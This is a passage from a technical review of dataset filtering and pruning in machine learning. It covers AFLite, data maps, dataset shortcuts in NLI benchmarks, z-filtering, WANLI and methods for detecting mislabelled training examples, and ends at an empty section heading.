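*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) derives the exact best subset for a similar linear model trained with squared error. When $P$ is much larger than $N$ and both the labels and the ranking are perfect, this subset has only about $2N$ examples, all close to the boundary. Training on it gives a test error of about $0.23\,N/P$, while training on all the data gives an error proportional to $\sqrt{N/P}$, which falls much more slowly as $P$ grows.

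The next table applies Dohmatob's formulas to a million examples with 1,000 numbers each.

| Examples kept | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| All 1,000,000 | 0.76% |
| Random 2,000 | 21% |
| The 2,000 nearest the boundary | 0.027% |
| 2,000 in a thin band very near the boundary, but not touching it | 0.023% |
| 2,000 in a thin band one standard deviation from the boundary | 0.038% |

The last row suggests that the improvement comes mainly from training on examples at similar distances from the boundary, rather than from their hardness. Squared error pushes the student's score towards exactly +1 or −1 on every example, but a linear score grows with distance from the boundary, so it cannot fit near and far examples equally well. It can fit examples almost perfectly if they are all at nearly the same distance, which is why a band of medium-hard examples does nearly as well as the best band.

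The size of the gain also depends on the loss function. Dohmatob links the slow improvement on full data to losses such as squared error. Most classifiers, including RoBERTa, use a logistic type of loss. In Sorscher and colleagues' setting, which does not use squared error, the error on unfiltered data already falls in proportion to $N/P$. So we should expect smaller gains in practice than the table suggests.

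When $P$ is much smaller than $N$, the best subset is the easiest 54% of the examples, provided the ranking is perfect. With 100 parameters per example, training on this subset instead of all the data lowers the error only from 47.5% to 47.1%. In a simulation where the ranking was 36° off, keeping all the data was best.

This case may help explain the WinoGrande failure. With so little data, the trained student is close to a plain average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. For subsets of the same size, its advantage over guessing is proportional to the examples' average distance from the boundary, measured in standard deviations:

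| Subset (17% of the data) | Average distance |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 0.80 |
| Hardest | 0.11 |
| Hardest, with a tenth replaced by the easiest | 0.36 |

The hardest examples give only about an eighth of the random subset's advantage, and replacing a tenth of them more than triples that share. However, the linear model matches the WinoGrande results only loosely. High variability differs from a small margin, and RoBERTa is nonlinear and pretrained. The mixed subset is still worse than a random one in the linear model, whereas on WinoGrande it was better in-distribution. The linear model also doesn't predict the sudden drop to chance between 25% and 17%, which looks more like a training failure than a gradual loss of information.

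### What happens when labels are unreliable

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) studies training on labels from a teacher that may be imperfect. It proves that if you keep a fixed share of a very large dataset and rank examples accurately by difficulty, keeping the hardest is best when the labels are right, and keeping the easiest is best when the teacher is systematically off. This makes sense because a teacher with a slightly wrong decision boundary mostly mislabels examples near the true boundary, which are the hard ones.

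Simulations compared different amounts of selection with no selection, across four combinations of dataset size and label quality. Keeping the hardest examples beat keeping everything only when data was plentiful and the labels were good. In the other three cases, training on all the data was best.

Their ImageNet experiment used labels from a model instead of the original ones. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard examples worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. Training on more images also made the model's labels better, so this experiment does not separate the effect of data quantity from that of label quality.

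Easy examples can also be the better ones to keep when some labels are randomly wrong. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) reports that removing the examples a first model misclassified improved accuracy on a simulated dataset with 20% of its labels flipped.

These theorems all concern linear models and assume that test inputs have the same distribution as training inputs. None includes a shortcut that fails at test time, so the theorems are about learning efficiently and don't show whether filtering makes a model more robust. Their conditions are also hard to check for a model like RoBERTa, because pretraining makes parameter count a poor guide to how much data the model needs.

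### The cost of finding the examples

Each training run takes less compute on a smaller dataset, but filtering requires scoring the full dataset first. The table compares the compute used for scoring with that of one ordinary training run on all the data, based on the published settings. It leaves out the prediction passes and AFLite's linear classifiers, which take comparatively little compute.

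| Method and dataset | Models trained for scoring | Cost, in full training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data map, WinoGrande | One, on all the data | 1 |
| AFLite, SNLI | One, on 10% of the data | 0.1 |
| AFLite, ImageNet | One, on 20% of the data | 0.2 |
| EL2N, CIFAR-10 | Ten, for 20 epochs each (a full run is 200) | 1 |
| EL2N, SVHN | Ten, for 40 epochs each (a full run is 200) | 2 |

Sorscher and colleagues used the EL2N score in most of their smaller experiments. It measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label early in training, averaged over several networks. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

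Using a data map to train a single model takes more compute than training on all the data. Making the map takes one full run and training on the selected third takes another third of a run, for a total of 1.33 runs. The map saves compute only when it is reused for two or more models, for instance when researchers train with several seeds or learning rates. AFLite can save compute even for one model. On ImageNet, the warm-up model and the final model together take about 0.6 of a full run, although the final model is much worse on ImageNet-A.

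Examples can be scored without a full training run. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that variability measured in a run they stopped early correlated well with variability from a full run, though they used full runs for their own selections. Stopping too early can make the ranking less useful. On SVHN, Sorscher and colleagues got clearly better results from selection when the scoring network had trained for 40 epochs instead of 4.

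Sorscher and colleagues also developed a score that needs no labels. It groups images by their features in a pretrained model and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard. Training on the 80% of ImageNet selected by this score gave 90.5% top-5 accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the best score, which takes much more computation, and 89.9% for random selection. They suggest that developers could avoid repeating the scoring by publishing selected datasets for many others to train on.

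### Keeping all the data but changing the weights

Instead of deleting easy examples, one can give them less weight in the loss:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} q_i\,\ell_i(w)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ and $q_i$ is the example's weight. Removal is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1. Intermediate weights would let a model keep learning from easy examples while giving hard ones more influence, which might avoid the failure on small ambiguous subsets.

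There is little direct evidence on whether it is better to select a subset of examples or to weight them all. Dohmatob's general theory covers any weights, but the proofs about the best subset for classification compare only weights of 0 and 1. Swayamdipta and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Chang and colleagues that weights all examples using scores much like confidence and variability, but they did not test it against their own selections.

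Le Bras and colleagues cite one comparison that favours removal, by Sagawa and colleagues (2020). It covers datasets in which a shortcut works for a majority of examples and fails for a minority. When a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data, and the goal is high accuracy on the group where it does worst, Sagawa and colleagues recommend removing some of the majority rather than giving the minority more weight. Reweighting probably helps less because such a model can fit every training example whatever the weights, so it can still use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the exceptions.

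## Whether predictable examples are the ones with shortcuts

The argument for filtering assumes that easy examples contain shortcuts, but a high predictability score does not show that an example has one. AFLite's classifiers may instead be using a real skill that the warm-up model has already learned. Distinguishing shortcuts from skills requires other evidence, such as which cues filtering removes and how well people do on the remaining examples.

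### Accuracy on filtered datasets

Le Bras and colleagues made three filtered versions of SNLI, using features from RoBERTa, from BERT, and from ESIM with GloVe, an older network that uses fixed word vectors. They then trained and tested models on each version.

| Source of AFLite's features | Training pairs | RoBERTa | BERT | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
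| No filtering | 550,000 | 92.6% | 91.3% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| ESIM with GloVe | 138,000 | 78.9% | 74.7% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 61.8% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 57.0% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

Hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which supports the claim that predictable pairs carry shortcuts. The new accuracy is still well above the one third expected from random guessing, but some of the gap may come from an uneven mix of labels in the filtered data, since always guessing the most common label would also beat one third.

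Comparing the filtered versions with each other is less encouraging. Replacing ESIM's features with RoBERTa's lowers hypothesis-only accuracy by another 5 points, but it lowers RoBERTa's accuracy with both sentences by 16. Le Bras and colleagues also tested a baseline that uses only the association between single words and labels. It scored 54.5% on full SNLI and 41.1%, 41.5% and 41.9% on the three filtered versions. The weakest filtering model had therefore already removed most of the cues that these two baselines can detect. The stronger models mainly removed more pairs that RoBERTa solves using the premise. Some of those pairs may contain shortcuts that involve both sentences, such as word overlap, but genuine inferences also involve both sentences.

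Human accuracy also fell, by 10 points. It should have stayed the same if AFLite had removed only pairs with shortcuts and people found these no easier than other pairs. However, Le Bras and colleagues calculated human accuracy from the five annotator labels that come with SNLI's development set, not from a new test, so it measures how often individual annotators match the recorded label. Wrong labels among the remaining pairs would also lower it. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples along with those that contain shortcuts.

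The published examples of removed pairs include some with shortcuts and some without. In one, a woman is preparing to run on a treadmill, and the hypothesis has her preparing to sleep on it. Crowd workers often used sleep to write contradictions, so this pair seems to contain a shortcut. So does a neutral pair about three young men watching tennis, whose hypothesis adds "because their brother is playing." But AFLite also removed a pair whose premise describes a little girl with a hat and whose hypothesis is "The girl is wearing a hat." That answer is obvious from the meaning of the sentences. Among the pairs AFLite kept, "People are throwing tomatoes at each other" entails that they are having a food fight, and recognizing this takes some knowledge of the world.

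On MultiNLI, filtering lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.2%, and its hypothesis-only accuracy from 60.3% to 44.4%. On QNLI, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.7%. (These figures follow the paper's text, since its table appears to swap the two datasets' labels.) A QNLI model that saw only the candidate answer sentence, without the question, fell from 63.9% to 59.4%. The full-input model lost 16 points and the answer-only model lost 4.5, so most of the accuracy lost on QNLI has little to do with the shortcut that a partial-input test can detect.

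### Whether a filtered test is fair to every model

Many filtered datasets serve as benchmarks, and a benchmark should not depend on which model its makers used as the filter. Phang and colleagues tested whether it does, using 18 pretrained models and four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They filtered the validation sets using features from each model in turn. They then evaluated separately fine-tuned copies of all 18 models on every filtered set and averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs.

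Stronger filtering models produced harder tests for nearly every model tested. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest filter, a large version of DeBERTa. Scores on the two common-sense tests fell less, and most models stayed far above chance.

The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to the next. Part of this is probably noise, since a few answers can move a model by several places when all 18 models score between 35% and 45%. But when models were tested on sets filtered using their own predictions, nearly every one fell several places from its rank on the full validation set, and none rose. Noise does not explain this, because random reshuffling would have moved some of the lower-ranked models up.

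The fairness objection to adversarial filtering is that the test is hardest for models that resemble the filter. If AFLite found only shortcuts that any model could use, removing them should not hurt the filtering model more than others. The extra penalty for that model suggests that AFLite also selects examples on which that particular model is weak.

The SNLI results of Le Bras and colleagues partly fit this pattern. RoBERTa beats BERT on every version, but by 9.6 points when BERT supplied the features and 5.6 when RoBERTa did. Their ImageNet results do not fit it. EfficientNet-B7 supplied the features for filtering, and its accuracy on the filtered validation set was 63.5%, down from 84.4%, but it still ranked first. The four ResNets, which have a different architecture, lost 27 to 32 points, while the four EfficientNets lost 21 to 26. All these models were trained from scratch, so none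 shared pretrained weights with the filter. Shared pretraining may therefore matter more than shared architecture, although the comparison does not prove it.

A similar penalty appears when people do the filtering. In rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, writers tried to fool RoBERTa-large. Phang and colleagues found that most models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored around chance on these rounds, but RoBERTa-large scored well below it. RoBERTa's absolute scores on Adversarial NLI are therefore hard to compare with other models' scores.

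Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, though they did not test this and it would take much more compute. For now, they advise evaluating many models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it.

### Shortcuts that remain in filtered benchmarks

A filter can also miss shortcuts that its model does not detect. GPT generated the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and the filter kept those that BERT-Large rated as plausible. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, to check every question in the validation set for faults. In a sample, Gemini's judgments agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

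Gemini found grammatical faults or typos in 24.1% of the correct endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. In 85.1% of the questions, at least one wrong ending contained something utterly implausible. A model might do well by picking the least faulty ending, without reasoning about the scene. The audit does not show how much current models rely on this shortcut.

Winograd-style puzzles come in pairs of twins with opposite answers, which provides a built-in check. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the twins to score models more strictly, and found that popular language models performed at chance without training on the task. They conclude that most of the apparent progress on such puzzles came from supervised training, not from common sense acquired in pretraining. This check is harder to apply to WinoGrande because AFLite removed the twins of many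 of the questions it kept.

### When every telltale word counts as a shortcut

So far, "shortcut" has meant a feature that is not part of the task, without specifying who decides what the task includes. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict position that no single feature in a language-understanding task should give any information about the label. If $x_i$ is the presence of a word and there are $k$ labels, $P(y \mid x_i)$ should be $1/k$ for every label $y$. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

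Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. It really is more common in positive reviews, so the correlation is not a quirk of annotation. But a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse the word's meaning. Gardner and colleagues therefore call the correlation spurious when the goal is to test understanding, but accept that it is useful for building a practical classifier.

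They also explain why such correlations are so common. Suppose that reviews with "amazing" are half positive and half negative in an unbiased collection. Someone assembling a dataset rejects each negative one with probability $r$ and draws again. The share of positive reviews among those with the word becomes

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

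With $r = 0.5$, the share is 67%. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not reduce it, and it makes the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure this with a z-statistic:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without any correlation, which is one third in SNLI. If 40% of a word's occurrences have that label, $z$ is 1.4 for a word that occurs 100 times and 14 for one that occurs 10,000 times. The significance cutoff, corrected for testing 28,000 words, is about 5.

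Many ordinary words in SNLI pass this cutoff, including "for" and "to" (linked to the neutral label) and "there" (linked to entailment). To see whether models pick up such weak cues, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. The model gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for words with high z-statistics than for words with low ones. Single words are strange inputs for an NLI model, so its behaviour on full sentences may differ.

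By this definition, a large share of SNLI pairs contain shortcuts, so the first claim in the argument for filtering becomes a matter of degree. Gardner and colleagues found some evidence for this weaker claim. They took the ambiguous pairs from SNLI's data map, balanced the labels, and compared them with a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words in the ambiguous pairs correlated significantly with a label. They describe this part of their analysis as not rigorous, but it is fairly direct evidence that data maps can find pairs with weaker word cues.

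### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing away every correlation between a word and a label cannot work, even though it seems the natural remedy if all such correlations are spurious. They treat filtering as a form of balancing because both aim to leave no simple cue that predicts the label.

Balancing single words across labels is not enough to remove shortcuts. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases, and it would then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing two-word phrases would leave the same problem with longer ones.

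Balancing every combination of features leaves nothing to learn. Suppose a task has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Neither input predicts the label by itself, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs as well means adding a copy of each pair with the opposite label, after which the inputs no longer predict the label at all. Balancing all combinations of words in a text dataset, up to the length of the longest document, has the same effect.

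Schwartz and Stanovsky expect adversarial filtering to move towards this extreme as filtering models improve, because a stronger model can exploit subtler patterns and so removes more examples. The SNLI table is consistent with this, since filtering with better features led to lower human accuracy. Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which models soon catch up with each filtered dataset. Within a year or two, the best scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande.

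Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some of these correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a statue that does not fit into a suitcase is usually too large. Both assumptions can be wrong, but text leaves so much unsaid that a reader needs such defaults, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn them. However, they do not want models to use social stereotypes as defaults.

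None of this rules out moderate filtering. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that it removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation, and they leave open whether it can remove all the shortcuts and still keep enough of the task. AFLite's stopping rules prevent extreme filtering, but Le Bras and colleagues had no principled way to find the best stopping point.

As alternatives, Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest adding examples with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, relying less on large-scale fine-tuning, and letting models decline to answer. They gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant, but the model called the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence.

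### Filtering by named features

One response to these objections is to state in advance which features a model should not use. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) does this with z-filtering. Its list for NLI contains single words and two-word phrases, the hypothesis's length (both absolute and relative to the premise's), its word overlap with the premise, and the prediction of a BERT model that sees only the hypothesis.

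Z-filtering builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds, for each label, the 20 features with the highest z-statistics in the data accepted so far. It then rejects any new example that has both that label and one of its 20 features. For example, it might reject a pair with "nobody" in the hypothesis if the label is contradiction but accept it if the label is entailment.

Unlike AFLite, this approach lets researchers see why an example was removed and argue about the list. But it covers only known shortcuts, which is the objection Le Bras and colleagues raised against manual methods. The hypothesis-only model broadens the list somewhat, since it can pick up cues that nobody has named.

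Removing examples this way did little by itself. Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on several versions of SNLI and tested it on the full test set and on its Hard subset, which contains the examples a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training data | Examples | SNLI | Hard part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full SNLI | 549,000 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Z-filtered SNLI | 127,000 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
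| Z-filtered SNLI and z-filtered generated pairs | 549,000 | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| The same, with more generated pairs | 928,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

Filtering lowered accuracy on the full test set by 5.5 points and left accuracy on the Hard part unchanged within the error. Wu and colleagues did not compare the filtered data with a random subset of 127,000 pairs, so the benefit of better data may have offset the harm from having less of it. Clear gains came only after they added pairs written by GPT-2, which they had trained to avoid the listed features. The Hard part also favours their method, because a hypothesis-only model was used to define that test and is also on the filter's list.

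The new data helped the better model less. Averaged over five tests, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base and 1.2 for RoBERTa-large. *FinNLI* (2025), a dataset of financial texts, later used z-filtering to lower the highest z-statistic among Llama-written pairs from 60 to 31. That is still far above chance, so models could exploit some of the remaining cues.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method for automatically identifying unwanted features from the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The user still has to inspect the results and decide which correlations to remove, and the method's mathematical guarantee does not apply to natural correlations.

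### Writing new examples from ambiguous ones

The makers of *WANLI* used a data map to decide what to add instead of what to delete. They started from MultiNLI and a RoBERTa-large model trained on it, and worked in four stages:

1. Take a pair from the most ambiguous 25% of the map, and find four pairs with the same label that the model represents similarly. These often call for the same kind of reasoning.
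2. Show all five to GPT-3 and have it write new pairs in the same pattern.
3. Keep the half of the new pairs on which the model's predictions varied most across its training checkpoints.
4. Have two crowd workers label each pair, and revise or discard it if necessary.

One group of MultiNLI pairs depended on percentages that add up to 100. GPT-3 used that group to produce a new pair, with the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis that 99 percent were occupied. The finished dataset has 102,885 training pairs and 5,000 test pairs.

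The next table compares RoBERTa-large models trained on different data. "Z-Aug" is a set of generated pairs from Wu and colleagues, who z-filtered them to avoid reinforcing the cues in MultiNLI. FEVER-NLI is a fact-checking dataset in NLI form.

| Test set | MultiNLI | MultiNLI and Z-Aug | WANLI | MultiNLI and WANLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HANS | 78.1% | 80.5% | 89.3% | 82.0% |
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5% | 66.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
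| Adversarial NLI | 32.4% | 33.4% | 41.1% | 36.8% |
| QNLI | 52.7% | 57.7% | 81.4% | 68.4% |
| FEVER-NLI | 68.3% | 68.7% | 70.1% | 70.8% |

Models trained on WANLI were more accurate than models trained on MultiNLI on all eight out-of-distribution test sets in the study, even though WANLI has about a quarter as many pairs. Adding MultiNLI to the WANLI training data lowered accuracy on seven of the eight. This is some of the best evidence that a large number of mostly easy examples can do harm. The gains are also much larger than those from deleting examples in most earlier experiments.

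It is less clear how much of the gain comes from starting with ambiguous pairs, because WANLI also differs from MultiNLI in who wrote the pairs, how people checked them and how common each label is. WANLI does not include a version built from randomly chosen MultiNLI pairs, because each variant would have needed its own round of human labeling.

WANLI has shortcuts too. With balanced labels and equal amounts of data, a simple hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI. But a premise-only classifier scored 42.9% on WANLI, whereas premises alone cannot predict labels in MultiNLI because each one appears with all three. Some of the words that predict labels in WANLI are also new, such as "second" and "was", and have no obvious connection to the labels.

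## Mislabelled examples and how filtering concentrates them

Two people labelled every new pair in WANLI. AFLite and data maps use the recorded labels without checking them. This is risky for any filter that removes easy examples, because a wrong label makes an easy example look hard.

In one SNLI pair, the premise describes pedestrians walking down a street and the hypothesis is "The pedestrians are outside." The pair is labelled contradiction, although the premise plainly entails the hypothesis. Swayamdipta and colleagues found it in the hard-to-learn region of their map. AFLite's classifiers train on thousands of mostly correct pairs, so nearly all of them would probably predict entailment. A classifier that relied on shortcuts would do the same, since short, general hypotheses are typical of entailment in SNLI. If 55 of 57 held-out predictions are entailment, the pair's predictability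 score is at most 0.04, and AFLite keeps it. With the correct label, the score would be 0.96, and AFLite would probably remove the pair early.

The best direct evidence for this mechanism comes from Phang and colleagues, who checked how often crowd workers agreed on the labels of validation examples in SNLI and MultiNLI. The examples that AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement, whichever model supplied the features. Those it kept had lower agreement, and agreement was lower still when the filtering model was stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were mislabeled, ambiguous, or just difficult enough for a careless worker to get wrong.

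Le Bras and colleagues print six SNLI pairs that AFLite kept, and some of these also look doubtful. In one, the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" is labelled neutral, though many readers would call it entailment. PVI also comes from held-out predictions, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found wrong labels among the examples with the lowest PVI in both SNLI and CoLA. One of the lowest-scoring CoLA sentences is "Cynthia chewed.", which is labelled ungrammatical.

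### Flipping labels in WinoGrande

To test whether wrong labels end up in the hard-to-learn region, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training questions, or about 400. They chose easy-to-learn questions, whose original labels were probably right, so a flip was unlikely to correct an existing mistake. They then retrained RoBERTa-large and made a new map. The flipped questions had lower confidence than before, and some also had higher variability.

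Next, they trained a linear classifier to separate flipped questions from clean ones using only confidence. It reached an F1 of 100% on a balanced test set. A classifier using only variability reached 70%. Variability works less well because it is low both for questions the model always gets right and for those it always gets wrong.

The perfect score is weak evidence of performance on natural errors. Flipping the label of an easy question creates the most obvious kind of wrong label, because the model would otherwise assign high probability to the correct answer. Annotators probably make more of their mistakes on difficult questions, where the model is also less confident in the correct answer.

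Swayamdipta and colleagues then applied the confidence classifier to the original datasets. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande questions and about 15,000 of 500,000 SNLI pairs. Two of the researchers re-annotated a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the recorded labels or the classifier's output. (The paper gives the sample as 50 of each, although WinoGrande had only 31 flagged questions.)

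| Dataset | Flagged examples that were wrong or ambiguous | Unflagged examples that were wrong or ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

Flagged examples are clearly more likely to have problems than unflagged ones, but nearly all examples are unflagged, so the percentages in the last column represent many examples. In SNLI, 4% of the unflagged pairs is around 19,000, compared with about 11,000 problem pairs among those flagged. In WinoGrande, 13% of the unflagged questions is about 5,000, compared with about 20 among those flagged. These estimates are rough, since 4% of a sample of 50 is only two pairs, and they include ambiguous examples as well as wrong ones. Still, the classifier seems to find some bad labels but miss most of them.

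In preliminary experiments, retraining without the flagged questions hardly changed accuracy on WinoGrande, which is unsurprising because they make up less than 0.1% of the training set.

### How much filtering could raise the share of wrong labels

Suppose that a share $\eta$ of a dataset has wrong labels, and that a filter keeps a fraction $\rho$ of all examples and a fraction $s$ of the wrongly labeled ones. The share of wrong labels after filtering is

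$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, s}{\rho}$$

The share of mislabelled examples rises whenever the filter keeps them at a higher rate than examples in general ($s > \rho$). AFLite's smallest version of SNLI has 92,000 pairs, about 17% of the original. If all 15,000 flagged pairs survived ($s = 1$), their share would rise from about 3% to 16%. In the larger filtered version, with 182,000 pairs, it would rise to 8%. If half of the flagged pairs survived, their share would be 8% in the smallest version and 4% in the larger one.

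The 16% is an upper bound for the flagged pairs, and nobody has measured how many of them AFLite keeps. The bound is slightly too high because the warm-up model uses up a tenth of the dataset, probably including about 1,500 of the flagged pairs. About a quarter of the flagged pairs may also have correct labels. But the calculation leaves out the wrong labels that the confidence classifier missed, and AFLite may also keep many of these. Wrong labels may account for part of the 10-point fall in human accuracy on filtered SNLI.

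Wrong labels do disproportionate damage in a test set because they penalise models that answer correctly. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42.5% of the validation examples in FOLIO, a dataset of logical reasoning problems with translations into formal logic. Correcting the errors in FOLIO and a similar dataset raised the accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 points. Filtering did not cause these errors, but a filter that concentrated wrong labels could distort a benchmark in the same way.

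### Why AFLite removed flipped labels in a synthetic test

One result from the planted-shortcut test seems to contradict this. Le Bras and colleagues flipped the labels of some examples that carried the shortcut, in the dataset with the widest separation between its two classes. AFLite removed most of the mislabelled examples.

The likely explanation is that the shortcut agreed with the flipped label. AFLite's linear classifiers could use only the extra features in this test, and AFLite removes an example only if at least 75% of its held-out predictions match the recorded label. A flipped example could reach that score only if its extra features pointed to the flipped label:

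- If the features matched the original label, the classifiers would predict that label and be marked wrong. The example would get a low score, and AFLite would keep it.
- If the features matched the flipped label, the classifiers would predict the flipped label and be marked right. The example would get a high score, and AFLite would remove it.

Le Bras and colleagues don't state which label the features matched, but the removals fit only the second case.

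Whether AFLite removes a mislabelled example therefore depends on whether its label can be predicted from other examples. A random slip, like the one about the pedestrians, doesn't fit the patterns in the rest of the dataset, so AFLite keeps it. But AFLite may well remove an error that follows a shortcut. If a hurried worker marks every hypothesis containing "not" as a contradiction, some of those labels will be wrong, but they will agree with the usual association in SNLI.

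Data maps have the opposite weakness when researchers use them to find errors. A model can be highly confident in a wrong label that follows a shortcut. This would place the example in the easy-to-learn region, where the confidence classifier would not flag it. Many of the tweets in African American English that annotators wrongly marked as toxic may be errors of this kind.

### Telling wrong labels from hard examples

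A low confidence score alone cannot show why an example is hard. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) divides hard examples into three broad types: mislabeled examples, outliers, and atypical but valid ones. Deleting every low-confidence example would remove examples of all three types, including some that a model needs.

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, compare the network's score for the recorded label with its highest score for any other class. They reason that a photograph of a bird labelled "dog" pushes the network towards "dog", while the correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". A photograph of an unusual breed of dog is also hard to classify, but no other class competes as strongly with its label.

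The area under the margin, or AUM, averages this contest over $E$ epochs:

$$\text{AUM}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(z_{y}^{(e)} - \max_{j \ne y} z_{j}^{(e)}\right)$$

Here $z_j^{(e)}$ is the network's raw score for label $j$, before conversion to a probability, and $y$ is the recorded label. The difference between two labels' raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.4. If the other two labels get 0.3 each, the margin is 0.29. If one of them gets nearly all of the remaining 0.6, the margin is about −0.41. Confidence is 0.4 in both cases, but only the second suggests that a particular other label is correct.

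AUM still needs a cutoff, and zero is a poor choice. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labeled examples had a negative AUM when 40% of all labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues therefore create errors of their own:

1. Move a random $1/(c+1)$ of the examples into an invented extra class, where $c$ is the number of real classes. Their new labels are certain to be wrong.
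2. Train a network, stopping before it has memorised the difficult examples, and compute every example's AUM.
3. Find the AUM value that 99% of the invented-class examples fall below, and flag every other example at or below it.
4. Repeat with different examples in the invented class, so that the first group also gets checked.

When there were many random label errors, the method's precision (the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled) and recall (the share of mislabelled examples that it flags) were consistently 90% or higher. It did less well on CIFAR-100 and a 200-class image set when errors were rare, which is closer to the situation in SNLI.

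Removing the flagged examples can greatly reduce test error when enough labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, it cut test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, while training on only the correctly labelled examples gave 9.7%. On CIFAR-100 with no added errors, removing 13% of the data lowered test error by 1.2 points.

Later work has tried to separate mislabelled examples from hard ones more clearly. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) reports that the AUM values of clean and corrupted examples overlap moderately under the usual training loss. Changing the loss widened the gap between the two averages from 3.2 to 3.8 standard deviations. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) reports that most methods could remove wrong labels or keep hard examples, but not do both well. The exception combined an example's accuracy during training with its distance from the centre of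 its class in the network's feature space.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, studied medical images, which even experts can find hard to label correctly. They began with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many labels. A mislabeled image and a hard but correctly labeled one could have almost identical entropy curves, but the model's predictions eventually matched the recorded labels of hard images and kept differing from those of mislabeled ones. Their score therefore adds an epoch's entropy when the model's top prediction matches the recorded label and subtracts it otherwise. A confident prediction that contradicts the label has low entropy and barely changes the score, so the method works only if the model stays uncertain about mislabeled images, as it did in their data.

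All of these signals fade if a model trains long enough to memorise the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, address this by using gradients, the changes that training on an example would make to the network's weights. Memorising an example shrinks its gradient but preserves much of the gradient's pattern. Their method flags an example if relabelling it as the most similar other class makes its gradient pattern fit its class better.

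They tested this on two photograph datasets in which 40% of the labels were real human errors. Precision was 94–98% and recall was 31–72%, depending on the dataset and model. The models had already memorised 99–100% of the wrong labels, so checking whether the model's prediction disagreed with the label found at most 1% of the errors.

The method's precision would be lower on a cleaner dataset. In the best case, with 97% precision and 72% recall, it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the correct labels. At the same rates, its precision would be only about 60% on a dataset with 3% wrong labels, because there would be far more correct labels for each wrong one.

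### Labels on which people reasonably disagree

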